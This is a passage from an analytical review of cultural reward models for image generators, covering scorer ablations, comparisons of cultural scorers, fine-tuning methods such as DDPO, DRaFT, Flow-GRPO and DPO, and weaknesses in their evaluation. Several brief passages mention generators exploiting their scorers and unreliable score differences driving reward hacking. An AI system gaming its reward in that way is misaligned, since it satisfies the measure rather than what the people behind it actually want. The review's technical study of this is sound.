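| Full scorer | 83.49% | 0.53 |
| Without the attention step | 81.10% | 0.47 |
| With the projector frozen | 77.43% | 0.47 |
| Without the instruction | 74.68% | 0.43 |

The test set has only about 500 pairs, so the attention step's 2.4-point gain amounts to about 12 pairs. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of three or four percentage points. The comparison between versions is somewhat more precise because they all ranked the same pairs, but Chang and Chen report no repeated training runs. The attention step probably helps, though its benefit could be much smaller or larger than 2.4 points.

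The earlier study by Zhou and colleagues supports the idea that the step helps with some judgements more than others. They introduced the same step, under the same name and on the same base model, although Chang and Chen do not cite them. In their tests, it raised accuracy on unsafe images from 81.1% to 92.1% (leaving out ties) and on distorted images from 87.7% to 91.2%. Accuracy on agreement with the prompt fell slightly, from 68.6% to 66.2%. A second look at the picture seems most useful when the judgement depends on what the picture contains rather than on whether it matches the prompt. Cultural accuracy depends on both, so a modest gain is plausible.

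Freezing the projector had a larger effect, a loss of about 30 pairs. This may be because, in the formulas, the attention step gets all its image features through the projector, so freezing the projector leaves those features unadjusted for cultural details.

Removing the instruction caused the largest drop, about 44 pairs, which Chang and Chen take as evidence that the instruction guides the scorer towards cultural details. But they trained the scorer with the instruction in every example and removed it only for testing, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar kind of input. Removing any long text that had been present throughout training might also have lowered the accuracy.

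A fairer test would train a second scorer without the instruction and compare the two. Because the instruction is the same for every picture, it cannot provide information about a particular culture. It would mainly activate knowledge the base model already has, and a scorer trained without it might learn to use the same knowledge from the human ratings. The real benefit of the instruction is probably smaller than 8.8 points, but without that experiment nobody can say by how much.

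### Scorers that answer other questions

Other cultural scorers take different inputs and produce different outputs. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language models to judge whether behaviour in a picture is socially acceptable in a named country. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) introduces CultDiff-S, which measures how closely a generated picture resembles real ones. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) trains a filter for Arabic and English text that scores harmlessness and cultural alignment separately.

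| Scorer | What goes in | What comes out | Training labels from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Model | Picture and prompt | One number | People | Mainly accuracy |
| NORMVIZ classifier | Picture and country | One of three labels, with an explanation | AI models | Acceptability of the behaviour shown |
| CultDiff-S | Generated picture and real picture | Degree of similarity | People, plus automatic matching of real pictures | Accuracy, as resemblance |
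| FanarGuard | Written prompt and answer | Two numbers from 1 to 5 | AI models | Acceptability, partly mixed with general safety |

*NORMVIZ* sorts behaviour in a named country into three categories: culturally significant, inappropriate and neutral. In one example, giving a plate with four koi fish as a present in Japan is inappropriate because the Japanese word for "four" can sound like the word for "death", while giving a plate with three fish is neutral. A scorer that checks only whether the fish and the plate look Japanese would have no basis for distinguishing the two pictures.

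The test set consists of 3,272 pairs of pictures like these from 16 countries. Three people from the relevant country labelled both pictures in each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs where a majority agreed on the labels. The training data has weaker labels. Yerukola and colleagues took social norms that other researchers had extracted from web pages, used GPT-4o to turn them into image descriptions and explanations, and generated about 64,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3. A program filtered out pictures that matched their descriptions poorly, but nobody from the countries checked the rest. If Stable Diffusion 3 drew four fish instead of the three described, and the filter missed it, the picture kept the wrong label.

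Training still raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open model, from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above the 25.3% scored by Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 21 untrained models. An answer counts as correct only if the model labels both pictures in a pair correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 11% of the time. But the trained model failed on almost three-quarters of the pairs and was particularly weak at recognising inappropriate behaviour. Its accuracy for Argentina fell by 11.5 points after training.

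In another experiment in the same study, Yerukola and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, and GPT-5.2 improved from 22.7% to 45.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in seeing what the pictures showed, but the model still got more than half of the pairs wrong when it didn't have to interpret a picture. Chang and Chen's attention step can help a scorer count the fish by looking at the image tokens again, but it can't help if the model doesn't know why four fish are a problem.

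Another limitation is that the classifier judges only whether the behaviour in a picture is acceptable, while people also care whether a generated picture portrays the culture acceptably. A picture of a bearded Pakistani man drinking tea breaks no social norm, so the classifier would presumably label it neutral or better, even though workshop participants objected to seeing only such men. A user may also have a legitimate reason to request a picture of bad manners, such as illustrating a travel guide, and the classifier would flag the picture even though it matches the request.

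**Resemblance to real pictures.** CultDiff-S scores a generated picture, such as one of an Azerbaijani rice dish, by comparing it with a real picture of the same thing. It turns each picture into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, without using a prompt. For the human judgements, three raters in each of ten countries compared generated pictures of buildings, clothes and food with three real pictures from a web search and rated the similarity from 1 to 5.

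Bayramli and colleagues treated an average of 3 or more as a match and anything lower as a mismatch. They added pairs of real pictures that needed no ratings, such as two photographs of the same landmark (a match) or of different landmarks (a mismatch). If d is the distance between the two lists of numbers, the loss for one pair is:

u · d² for a match

u · max(0, M − d)² for a mismatch

Training pulls matching pictures together and pushes mismatched ones apart until they are at least a distance M from each other. The weight u is 1 for pairs of real pictures and otherwise depends on the human rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Oddly, this gives the worst pictures among the mismatches the smallest weights. With the usual rescaling, a picture with an average rating of 1.2 has a weight of 0.05 and one with 2.8 has a weight of 0.45, so a borderline failure counts nine times as much as an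 obvious one.

The finished scorer, CultDiff-S, agreed only weakly with people, with a correlation of 0.16 (or 0.18 if only the order of the pictures counts). Bayramli and colleagues describe this as notably higher than the correlations of existing measures, which ranged from −0.14 to 0.05. However, LPIPS, the measure at −0.14, gives lower numbers to pictures that are more alike, so it should correlate negatively with people's judgements if it works. Ignoring the sign, the correlation for CultDiff-S was only about 0.02 stronger than that for LPIPS.

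CultDiff-S measures accuracy only in a limited sense, because it compares pictures. This makes sense for the Empire State Building, which looks much the same in every photograph, but less sense for a family dinner, where two equally accurate pictures can have little in common. The score does not include acceptability. The survey asked whether any picture was inappropriate or disturbing, but all 30 raters answered no, so a scorer could not have learned to judge acceptability from their answers.

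FanarGuard works only on text, but it is the clearest example of a scorer with separate outputs. It reads a prompt and an AI system's answer, then rates the answer's harmlessness and its alignment with Arab and Middle Eastern values, each from 1 to 5. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes the set of Arabic AI systems that includes FanarGuard, gives examples of answers that are safe but culturally misaligned. One is a recipe for a Caribbean cake soaked in rum, and another calls consensual sex before marriage a personal choice.

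Fatehkia and colleagues left factual accuracy out of the cultural score. They argue that people may forgive a factual error as minor but can feel disrespected by a violation of their norms. They also limited the score to norms that are widely recognised in Arab societies and did not try to represent differences between those societies. They chose topics such as inheritance, blasphemy and halal food after studying answers that users of the Fanar chat service had flagged.

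The training labels came from a panel of language models. Fatehkia and colleagues averaged the models' ratings for harmlessness but took the lowest rating for cultural alignment. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 would therefore give a score of 4 for harmlessness but 2 for cultural alignment. Taking the lowest rating protects against problems that only one model detects, much as the single "hateful" vote does in the gesture dataset. It also gives great influence to the strictest model, which may not be the most reliable. The researchers later compared four such models with human raters, and *Fanar 2.0* reports agreement ranging from 0.21 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

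FanarGuard did better than the models on that test, which contained 1,448 questions and answers rated by three people each. Its agreement with the raters was 0.54, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.64. Its average error was 0.79 points, about the same as the average difference of 0.80 between each rater and the mean of the other two. The error comparison slightly favours FanarGuard, because the researchers measured its error against the mean of all three raters, which is steadier than a mean of two. Still, a scorer trained on labels from AI models agreed with people fairly well. The result covers text about one region and may not carry over to pictures.

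### One score or several

A single score cannot show whether a picture failed on accuracy or acceptability. Suppose people rated the two separately from 0 to 1 and a scorer added the ratings. A street scene in Lahore with the right clothes and buildings but a demeaning portrayal of the people might get 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for acceptability. A scene with the wrong clothes that nobody objects to might get 0.3 and 0.9. Both total 1.2, so the Bradley-Terry model would predict that people are equally likely to prefer either one. Training a generator on this score would reward correcting the clothes as much as portraying the people respectfully, so the generator could keep raising its score by improving whichever was easier.

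The same problem appears even within accuracy. In Chang and Chen's examples, the two scores differ by 0.71 for the German church and by 0.70 for the taiko drummers. The church picture failed to show something the prompt asked for, while the drumming picture got something wrong that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The raters' comments explain how the faults differ, but the scorer reduces both to almost the same number.

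The instruction to penalise stereotypes doesn't solve this, because the training rewards the scorer only for predicting which picture had the higher human score. If raters scored a stereotyped picture higher because it matched the prompt, the training rewards the scorer for preferring that picture, despite the instruction. Nobody can tell from the final score whether stereotypes lowered it, or by how much.

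Separate scores make such failures visible. Zhou and colleagues trained a different set of LoRA weights for each criterion, so that one base model can judge agreement with the prompt, distortions or safety. Their attention step improved two of these judgements and slightly harmed the third, which a combined score could have hidden. FanarGuard produces both its scores at once, and its users can set a separate minimum for each. A school in Qatar could then reject the rum cake that a cooking website in Europe accepts, even if both apply the same standard for dangerous content.

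But two outputs measure different things only if their labels do. Fatehkia and colleagues told the models that rated harmlessness to also consider respect for Arab culture and Islamic values. An answer that insults a religious custom can therefore lose points on both scores, and a low harmlessness score doesn't always mean that the answer is dangerous. In the examples from *Fanar 2.0*, advice on making fake antivirus software that steals data fails on both scores, and so does a song in the style of the Quran, though people would probably object to them for different reasons.

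Training a generator also requires ranking pictures, so developers must eventually combine the scores. Adding them brings back the original problem, because a high accuracy score can make up for a low acceptability score. Requiring at least 0.5 on each would reject both Lahore pictures. Taking the lower of the two scores would rank a picture with 0.6 on each above either of them. Developers who choose any of these rules are deciding how much offence a correct detail can excuse. In a single-score model, that decision depends on whatever the raters happened to weigh, and developers cannot change it without retraining the model.

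A second output would be easy to add to Chang and Chen's scorer, because the final calculation needs only another list of weights like w, but suitable labels are harder to find. If trained on the stereotype answers in *CULTURALFRAMES*, the new output would partly measure accuracy again, since raters could also flag a picture for being wrong. The offence ratings in *CuRe* would fit better, but they mostly concern single items rather than the family meals, greetings and ceremonies that the scorer is meant to judge.

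## How an image generator is trained on the score

A developer can use a score without changing the generator, by discarding low-scoring pictures. Other methods change the generator's weights. Some of these use the score only to choose which pictures to train on, while others calculate how each pixel affects the score.

### Filtering and selecting pictures

To filter training data, a developer scores every captioned picture in a collection, drops those below a threshold and fine-tunes the generator on the rest. *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) applied this method to culture. The researchers built a benchmark called C3 (Challenging Cross-Cultural) and noticed that Stable Diffusion often failed to draw particular cultural objects, so they filtered their training pictures with a learned metric that accounts for how well the objects in a picture match the text. Judged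 on C3, filtering with this metric produced better training data than filtering with existing metrics, though matching objects to text mainly tests explicit expectations.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) also uses a filter, but applies it to finished pictures. The researchers built a separate scorer for each of three disability communities: people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. One designated leader per community rated up to 300 generated pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers fine-tuned a small vision-language model to predict the ratings. Three generators then produced pictures for 40 new prompts per community, and the filter kept those with a predicted rating of at least 4.

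The filters let through 20% to 50% of the pictures the leaders had rated 1 or 2, and 69% to 90% of those they had rated 4 or 5. Without the extra training, the same vision-language model let through 95% to 100% of both groups. The same leader supplied the training and test ratings for each community, so the result shows that a filter can learn one person's standard. The researchers defend this choice by saying that each leader had first agreed on that standard with other community members while assembling a library of 400 photographs.

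A filter's value also depends on how many of the generator's pictures are good. Suppose the filter keeps 80% of good pictures and 35% of bad ones, both within the reported ranges. If half of the candidates are good, about 70% of the pictures that pass will be good. If only a tenth are good, that share falls to about 20%.

A developer can use **best-of-n sampling** instead of a threshold. The generator makes n pictures for a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If a cultural scorer gives four pictures of a Hindu wedding 1.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.6, the user receives the first. This method suits a scorer like Chang and Chen's, whose scores are comparable only between pictures made from the same prompt.

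The method works only if at least one of the n pictures is good. If a generator includes a sacred fire in one wedding picture out of ten, a set of four pictures will include at least one with a fire 34% of the time, and a set of 16 will 81% of the time. If the generator never draws the fire, extra pictures don't help. With a set of 16, the generator has to make 16 pictures for every one the user sees, on every request.

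Evidence from text suggests that a cultural scorer can choose well. *CRISP* (2026) trained reward models on preferences between responses to cultural situations, then used them to pick the best of several responses from the same language model. On both of the paper's benchmarks, these reward models beat random selection and every general reward model tested, including much larger ones. For text, at least, training on cultural preferences seems to matter more than the size of the scorer.

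### Weighting pictures by their scores

The remaining methods alter the generator's weights, so it helps to know what ordinary training does. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, give the standard loss for flow models. If x₀ is random noise, x₁ is a real picture and t is a number between 0 and 1, the training program mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The network sees the mixture and the prompt, and estimates the direction from the noise to the picture. Its loss is the squared error of this estimate, v:

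loss = ‖v − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

For one pixel with a noise value of 0.2 and a picture value of 0.8, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.35 and the correct direction is 0.6. An estimate of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.01.

Reward-weighted fine-tuning keeps this loss but makes some pictures count more. The generator makes several pictures, the scorer rates them, and the training program multiplies each picture's loss by a weight such as e^(s/τ), where s is the score and τ controls how strongly the scores affect the weights. With τ = 0.5, the four wedding pictures would receive 47%, 17%, 26% and 10% of the total weight. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as one of the early ways to train image generators on a reward, and as comparatively stable.

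Because every weight is positive, the generator trains even on the worst wedding picture, though with less weight, and nothing pushes it away from that picture's faults. Pooling pictures from different prompts is also a problem, because the scorer never learned to compare them. With τ = 0.5, Chang and Chen's rejected picture of feijoada would count about twice as much as their rejected picture of the German church.

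### Treating each denoising step as a decision

DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), a method from 2023, treats image generation as a series of decisions. At each step in many diffusion models, the network proposes a slightly cleaner image, and the program draws the actual next image at random from close to that proposal. DDPO can therefore calculate how probable each step was and adjust the network's weights to make that step more or less probable in future.

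In its simplest form, the change to the weights is proportional to:

s × Σ ∇ ln p(next image | current image, prompt)

∇ is the direction to move the weights to make a step more probable, and Σ adds up these directions over all the steps. The score s multiplies the total, so training raises the probability of a picture's steps more if the picture scores 1.4 than if it scores 0.6. Algorithms of this type are called policy gradients.

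If every score is positive, the formula makes the steps that led to bad pictures more probable, as well as those that led to good ones. Developers therefore subtract an average from each score, so that only pictures with above-average scores become more probable.

A policy gradient needs only a number from the scorer, so the score could come from a neural network, a program that counts objects or even a person. But that one number has to guide dozens of steps. If a picture of taiko drummers gets a low score because the sticks miss the drum, the score doesn't identify the sticks as the problem, and the algorithm can isolate it only by comparing many pictures. Wang and colleagues report that these methods improved picture quality but needed a lot of computing power and careful tuning. DDPO's experiments also produced an early case of a generator exploiting its scorer.

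### Passing gradients back through the scorer

DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), another method from 2023, makes use of the fact that the scorer is usually a neural network too. The program can calculate how the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. It can then work backwards through the denoising steps to find how each of the generator's weights affected those pixels. If θ stands for the weights and x for the picture, the chain rule gives:

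ds/dθ = ds/dx × dx/dθ

In the picture of the taiko drummers, the first factor could be large around the ends of the sticks, and the update would change the weights to alter that part. A single picture therefore provides much more training information than it would with a policy gradient.

The full calculation goes back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. DRaFT includes a version that uses less memory because it goes back through only the last few steps. Liu and colleagues point out that these late steps mostly refine details, while the early ones determine the layout. The shorter calculation might therefore be good at correcting the pattern on a sari but poor at adding a fire and a priest to a scene that was laid out without them.

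This method also requires an unbroken calculation from the pixels to the score. Chang and Chen's scorer should qualify because it computes its number directly. A judge that writes its rating as text does not qualify, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rating the same. The precision that makes the method efficient also creates a risk, because following the gradient can produce small changes that raise the score but mean nothing to a person.

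### Comparing pictures within a group

Much recent work builds on Flow-GRPO (2025). It adapts group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method developed for language models, to flow models. Liu and colleagues count over 200 papers in this line of research since mid-2025. As in DDPO, the algorithm makes denoising steps more or less probable, but it judges each picture only against others made from the same prompt. One training step works as follows:

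1. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt.
2. The scorer gives each picture a score.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each picture's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number is called the picture's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes the steps that led to pictures with positive advantages more probable, and those that led to pictures with negative advantages less probable.

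The comparison within a group avoids the problem of the stew and the church, since only pictures from the same prompt compete.

Flow models need an adjustment before any of this can work. An ordinary flow model adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the same noise always gives the same picture and there are no probabilities to change. Flow-GRPO adds a small random nudge at each step, along with a correction that preserves the overall distribution of pictures. In simplified form, Liu and colleagues give the log-probability of a step as:

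ln p = −‖a − vΔt‖² / (2σ²Δt) + constant

Here a is the movement the image made, vΔt is the movement the network proposed, Δt is the length of the step and σ sets the amount of randomness. The closer the two movements are, the more probable the step. So training shifts the network's proposals towards the random nudges that led to a good picture and away from those that led to a bad one.

The full objective, as Wang and colleagues write it, is to maximise the average of the following over all pictures and steps:

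min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − η, 1 + η) A) − β KL

A is the advantage, and ρ is the probability of the step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that made the picture, so ρ starts at 1. Clipping keeps ρ between 1 − η and 1 + η. If η is 0.2 and the advantage is 1.37, the first term grows until ρ reaches 1.2 and then stays at 1.64, which keeps one high-scoring picture from changing the generator too much. The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the tuned generator from moving far from the original.

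For example, the four wedding pictures have a mean score of 1.0. Their differences from the mean are 0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.4, so the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared difference) is about 0.29. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the advantages in the third column of the table. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a group whose scores are almost equal.

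| Picture | Score | Advantage | Near-equal score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.37 | 1.004 | 1.37 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.34 | 0.999 | −0.34 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.34 | 1.001 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.6 | −1.37 | 0.996 | −1.37 |

In the second group, the standard deviation is 100 times smaller, so dividing by it makes the differences as large as those in the first group. The two groups therefore have equally large effects on the generator's weights. Yet the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 69% chance that people prefer A to D in the first group and a 50.2% chance in the second.

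If the score varies by a few thousandths with the shade of a wall, that shade determines which of the near-equal pictures the generator learns from. Random errors partly cancel out over many prompts, but a scorer that consistently rated golden light very slightly higher would push every near-tie in the same direction. Wang and colleagues call advantages that come from unreliable scores "illusory advantages", and cite earlier work that identified them as a main cause of reward hacking.

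Near-ties may be especially common for cultural prompts, because a generator tends to repeat a fault across pictures for the same prompt, as Nayak and colleagues found. If all the wedding pictures in a group lack a fire, the scorer cannot reward any of them for including one. The advantages will then come from other differences that affect the scores, such as the lighting or the number of garlands.

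Wang and colleagues train with a variant called Pref-GRPO, in which a judge compares the pictures in pairs and each picture's reward is based on how many comparisons it wins. This helps if the judge is better at comparing pictures than at scoring them one by one. But if A beats all three others, C beats two, B beats one and D beats none, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however narrow the wins were. Comparing pairs therefore doesn't solve the problem if the judge has no good reason to prefer one picture to another.

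Flow-GRPO gives all the steps that produce a picture the same advantage, although an early step may have decided whether there was room for a fire and a late one only how the flames looked. DenseGRPO, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues review, estimates the finished picture at each step and uses the change in the estimate's score as that step's reward. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the objects, numbers and colours specified in their prompts, DenseGRPO scored 0.74 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.71. Applying DenseGRPO to culture would mean scoring rough estimates made from unfinished pictures, but Chang and Chen trained their scorer only on finished ones.

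**Several scores.** A method called Multi-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each score and then adds them up with chosen weights:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

A developer could use one score for cultural accuracy and another for acceptability. Because each score is divided by its own standard deviation, neither would dominate just because its numbers were larger. However, if all the pictures in a group are equally acceptable, tiny differences in the acceptability score would still produce full-sized advantages, which could outweigh a real difference in accuracy.

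Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on two tests unrelated to culture, from 63% to 95% on GenEval and from 59% to 92% in rendering text. The rewards in those tests were fairly reliable because a program can count the apples in a picture or read the words on a sign, but no program can check in the same way whether a greeting looks right to people in Iran.

### Learning directly from ranked pairs

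*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) divides the main tuning methods into those that train on a reward model and those that learn from preference data without one. The best-known method of the second kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO training example contains a prompt, a preferred picture and a rejected one.

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, as Chang and Chen's training does, but replaces the scorer's output with a quantity calculated from the generator itself:

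r = β ln(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the generator being tuned makes the picture, p₀ is the same probability for the original generator, and β is a constant. A picture has a high r if tuning has made it more probable. The loss is Chang and Chen's with r in place of the score, so training raises r for the preferred picture relative to the rejected one.

The probability of a whole picture under a diffusion model is hard to calculate, so Diffusion-DPO uses the denoising error instead. *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this method as a direct transfer of DPO to image generation. The program adds noise to both pictures and measures how well the tuned and original generators estimate the noise. If tuning has reduced the error on a picture, the program treats that picture as more probable.

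Suppose the original generator's error is 0.10 on both pictures, and tuning changes it to 0.09 on the preferred picture and 0.11 on the rejected one. If r is 50 times the reduction in error, its values are 0.5 and −0.5, and the loss is 0.31. If tuning instead raises the errors to 0.11 and 0.14, the loss is lower, at 0.20, although the generator has become worse at both pictures. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two values of r, so it can fall even if the generator hasn't learned to make the picture people preferred.

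DPO needs no scorer during training, but a scorer can supply the pairs. *Emotion-Director* (2025) mentions earlier projects that had people choose the preferred pictures and another that tested whether AI models could do so. A cultural scorer could rank the four wedding pictures, supplying A as the preferred picture and D as the rejected one. The generator would then learn the scorer's mistakes, much as it does in Flow-GRPO, and DPO would not use the size of the gap between the scores.

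A developer could also skip the scorer and apply DPO directly to the roughly 2,300 human-ranked pairs that Chang and Chen used for training. That would avoid the scorer's errors, but the pairs mix pictures from four generators. A developer who tuned FLUX.1-dev, the lowest-rated of the four, might teach it GPT-Image's general look along with the cultural details that people preferred.

Another limitation is that each pair needs an overall winner. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) argues that two pictures made from the same prompt can have different strengths. Of the two Lahore street scenes, for example, one is accurate but demeaning and the other is inoffensive but wrong. The researchers developed a method that uses finer criteria and tested it on oil paintings with 150 prompts. People preferred its pictures to those from DPO-based training 63.5% of the time with one base generator and 84.1%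 with another. Similar criteria for culture would need separate labels for accuracy and acceptability.

### What developers have tried for culture

Most attempts to tune generators for culture have trained on chosen pictures rather than on a score. SCoFT, which used small collections of pictures from members of five cultures, adds a contrastive loss to ordinary fine-tuning. The loss pulls the generator's output towards a real picture from the community and pushes it away from what the untuned generator draws for the same caption. In simplified form, it is:

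loss = max(0, d₁ − d₂ + m)

d₁ is the distance from the output to the real picture, d₂ is the distance to the untuned generator's picture, and m is a margin. With a margin of 0.1, an output at a distance of 0.5 from the real picture and 0.3 from the untuned one has a loss of 0.3. Once the output is closer to the real picture by at least the margin, the loss is zero.

The contrastive loss trains the generator to move away from the untuned generator's pictures, without any reward model. It assumes that those pictures are worse, which is not always true. In a study, 51 participants from five countries found that tuning on the community pictures made the output more culturally relevant and less stereotyped, and that the contrastive loss improved it further. This is direct human evidence that tuning can help, but the tuning did not use a learned score.

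*Where Culture Fades* (2025) also reports gains from fine-tuning without a cultural reward. The researchers adjusted selected layers of a generator over 2,000 training steps, using one picture per step. Their generator scored 36.63 on the CultureVQA cultural test, while two other generators scored 23.05 and 21.65. A fairly short training run can apparently change a test score substantially, but such scores are weaker evidence than the judgement of people from the cultures concerned.

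*Fanar 2.0*, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, lists DPO among the features of its image generator, Oryx-IG, and mentions it again in the summary that opens the section on image generation. The detailed account that follows describes no preference pairs, no people or AI models choosing between pictures, and no DPO training step, so readers can't tell who supplied the preferences, if there were any.

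The training the developers do describe is ordinary fine-tuning on captioned pictures. They wrote more than 23,000 search terms for Arab and Islamic landmarks, clothes, food and daily life, partly with the help of AI and partly from Fanar users' prompts. They collected over two million pictures from Google Images and Flickr. An AI model labelled the pictures, and filters based on those labels removed low-quality, irrelevant and explicit ones, leaving about 480,000. The developers then used LoRA to tune FLUX.1-schnell, an openly available generator, for 200,000 steps with four pictures per step.

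Oryx-IG's developers use "preference" to mean what the generator draws when a prompt leaves something open. A generator may be able to draw a woman in a hijab but rarely do so unless asked. The developers tried to change such defaults through their choice of training pictures and a program that rewrites users' prompts before generation. Any cultural preferences Oryx-IG has therefore seem to come from the developers' search terms, filters and rewriting rules rather than from people's judgements of its pictures.

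To measure the result, the developers generated one picture for each of 1,000 prompts and had Gemini rate it from 0 to 100 on 12 criteria. Cultural compliance, which combines clothing and modesty, Islamic context and Arab culture, rose from 78.9 for the original generator to 85.5 for the tuned one. OpenAI's generator, which the Fanar developers had not tuned, scored 85.2. Visual quality, accuracy and agreement with the prompt each rose by 3 to 6 points, so part of the cultural gain may reflect better pictures overall.

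The developers estimate the error in their averages at less than 0.1 points, based on repeated ratings by Gemini. This measures how consistent Gemini's ratings are but not whether people in Qatar would agree with them, and the developers report no human ratings of the pictures. They count it as a success that Oryx-IG more reliably shows men in Arab settings in a thobe and ghutra, the traditional robe and headscarf. Gemini rated each picture separately, so its scores can't be used to tell whether the generator now draws nearly every Arab man that way.

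No known published study has trained an image generator on the score of a cultural reward model. Chang and Chen did not train a generator on theirs, and they leave both reinforcement learning and DPO to future work. The closest uses so far are selecting text responses and filtering finished pictures, neither of which changes a generator.

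## How well the score matches people's judgements

Researchers have mostly tested whether reward models score the better of two pictures higher. A model may do this when one picture has an obvious fault but fail to distinguish small faults from serious ones. Its scores may match people's judgements only for the countries and generators in its training data. It may also rank pictures correctly because of an irrelevant feature, such as the polished look of one generator, and then rank them wrongly when they all share that look.

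### Picking the better of two pictures

Chang and Chen compared their scorer with CLIPScore, PickScore, VQAScore and GPT-4o. PickScore is a CLIP-like model trained on users' choices between pictures. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model gives to "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, used here as a judge.

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation | Seconds per picture |
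|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.60% | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.01 |
| PickScore | 67.96% | 0.223 | 0.146 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 72.54% | 0.405 | 0.267 | 0.42 (over the internet) |
| VQAScore | 76.83% | 0.432 | 0.363 | 2.82 |
| Chang and Chen's scorer | 83.49% | 0.527 | 0.375 | 0.21 |

CLIPScore did about as well as random guessing, which would get 50% of the pairs right. The new scorer got about one pair in six wrong, and VQAScore, which uses a model more than twice as large, got nearly one in four wrong. A small model trained on about 2,300 comparisons can apparently rank clear cases better than general-purpose scorers.

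The size of the improvement is less certain. The test set has roughly 500 pairs (about 15% of the data), so chance alone could move the accuracy by about three points either way.

The five scorers also may not all have ranked the same pairs. If the test set had 545 pairs, the accuracies of the full scorer and of the three reduced versions that Chang and Chen tested all correspond to whole numbers of pairs. The full scorer, for example, would have ranked 455 correctly. None of the other four scorers' accuracies fits that total. One of them, 52.60%, would be 286.7 pairs. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and the researchers may have left out some pairs for the other scorers. But if those scorers ranked different pairs, part of the gap in accuracy could come from the choice of pairs.

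The other scorers were also at a disadvantage because none had trained on ratings from *CULTURALFRAMES*, while the new scorer had learned from the same pool of raters and the same four generators that appeared in the test. Chang and Chen acknowledge that they did not adapt the other scorers to pairs with clear differences, and that this may explain some of the gap.

Results from Nayak and colleagues suggest that learning to judge pictures in general can bring a model's scores closer to people's. They tested UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained on people's preferences and ratings, with no special focus on culture. Its correlation with the human alignment ratings was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the same model without that training. Chang and Chen did not include UnifiedReward in their comparison, so we can't tell how much of their scorer's lead comes from cultural judgements and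 how much from practice at judging generated pictures.

How well GPT-4o matches people's judgements depends on how researchers use it. In Nayak and colleagues' tests, VIEScore, which has GPT-4o rate pictures and explain its ratings, matched people's alignment ratings better than VQAScore did. In Chang and Chen's newer comparison, VQAScore did better than GPT-4o. Ties may partly explain the difference, because Chang and Chen count a pair as correct only if the preferred picture scores strictly higher. If GPT-4o rated in whole numbers, which they don't specify, every pair it rated equally counted as wrong.

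Leaving out the 9% of pairs with the closest human scores probably didn't raise the accuracy by much. If the scorer had done no better than chance on those pairs, its overall accuracy would still have been about 80%.

The remaining pairs are still easier than the pairs a scorer would judge in training. Each pair contains pictures from two generators, whereas the pictures in a training group come from one generator and often share the same fault. Chang and Chen warn that their results may not hold for subtle differences or for pictures that people disagree about.

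### Shortcuts that could raise the accuracy

Two features of the test could have let the scorer do well without much cultural knowledge. Nobody has shown that either did, but the published description doesn't rule it out.

The training and test data may contain the same pictures. A prompt in *CULTURALFRAMES* has up to four pictures, which can form up to six pairs. Chang and Chen do not state whether they kept all the pairs from one prompt together when they divided the data. If they divided the pairs at random, the training data could show picture A beating B and B beating C, while the test data included A against C. A scorer that had memorized A as good and C as bad would then rank the test pair correctly even if it had learned nothing about the culture.

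If the researchers split the pairs at random, pairs from the same prompt would often end up in both the training and test sets. For a prompt with three pairs, one of them in the test set, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of the other two was in the training set. A test set of 545 pairs would be slightly more than 15% of the data, which is weak evidence that the researchers split it by prompt instead, since prompts contribute different numbers of pairs.

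Judging from the design of the test, the scorer might also have learned to recognise the generators. People rated GPT-Image's pictures much higher on average than FLUX.1-dev's. If, for example, GPT-Image won 75% of its pairs against FLUX.1-dev, a scorer could rank 75% of those pairs correctly by always favouring GPT-Image's style, without any information about Iranian or Chilean culture.

The shortcut of recognising the generator would not work equally well in every country. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large follows prompts slightly better than FLUX.1-dev overall, but Nayak and colleagues found the opposite in Germany, Poland and Iran. Still, the shortcut could add several points to the accuracy but would be useless in training, where all the pictures in a group come from the same generator.

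Chang and Chen do not report how many test pairs a simple rule would get right by always choosing the image from the generator with the higher average rating. If that rule got 60% right, the scorer's 83% would be impressive, but if it got 78% right, most of the scorer's accuracy could come from detecting which generator made each image rather than from judging cultural content.

### Telling small faults from serious ones

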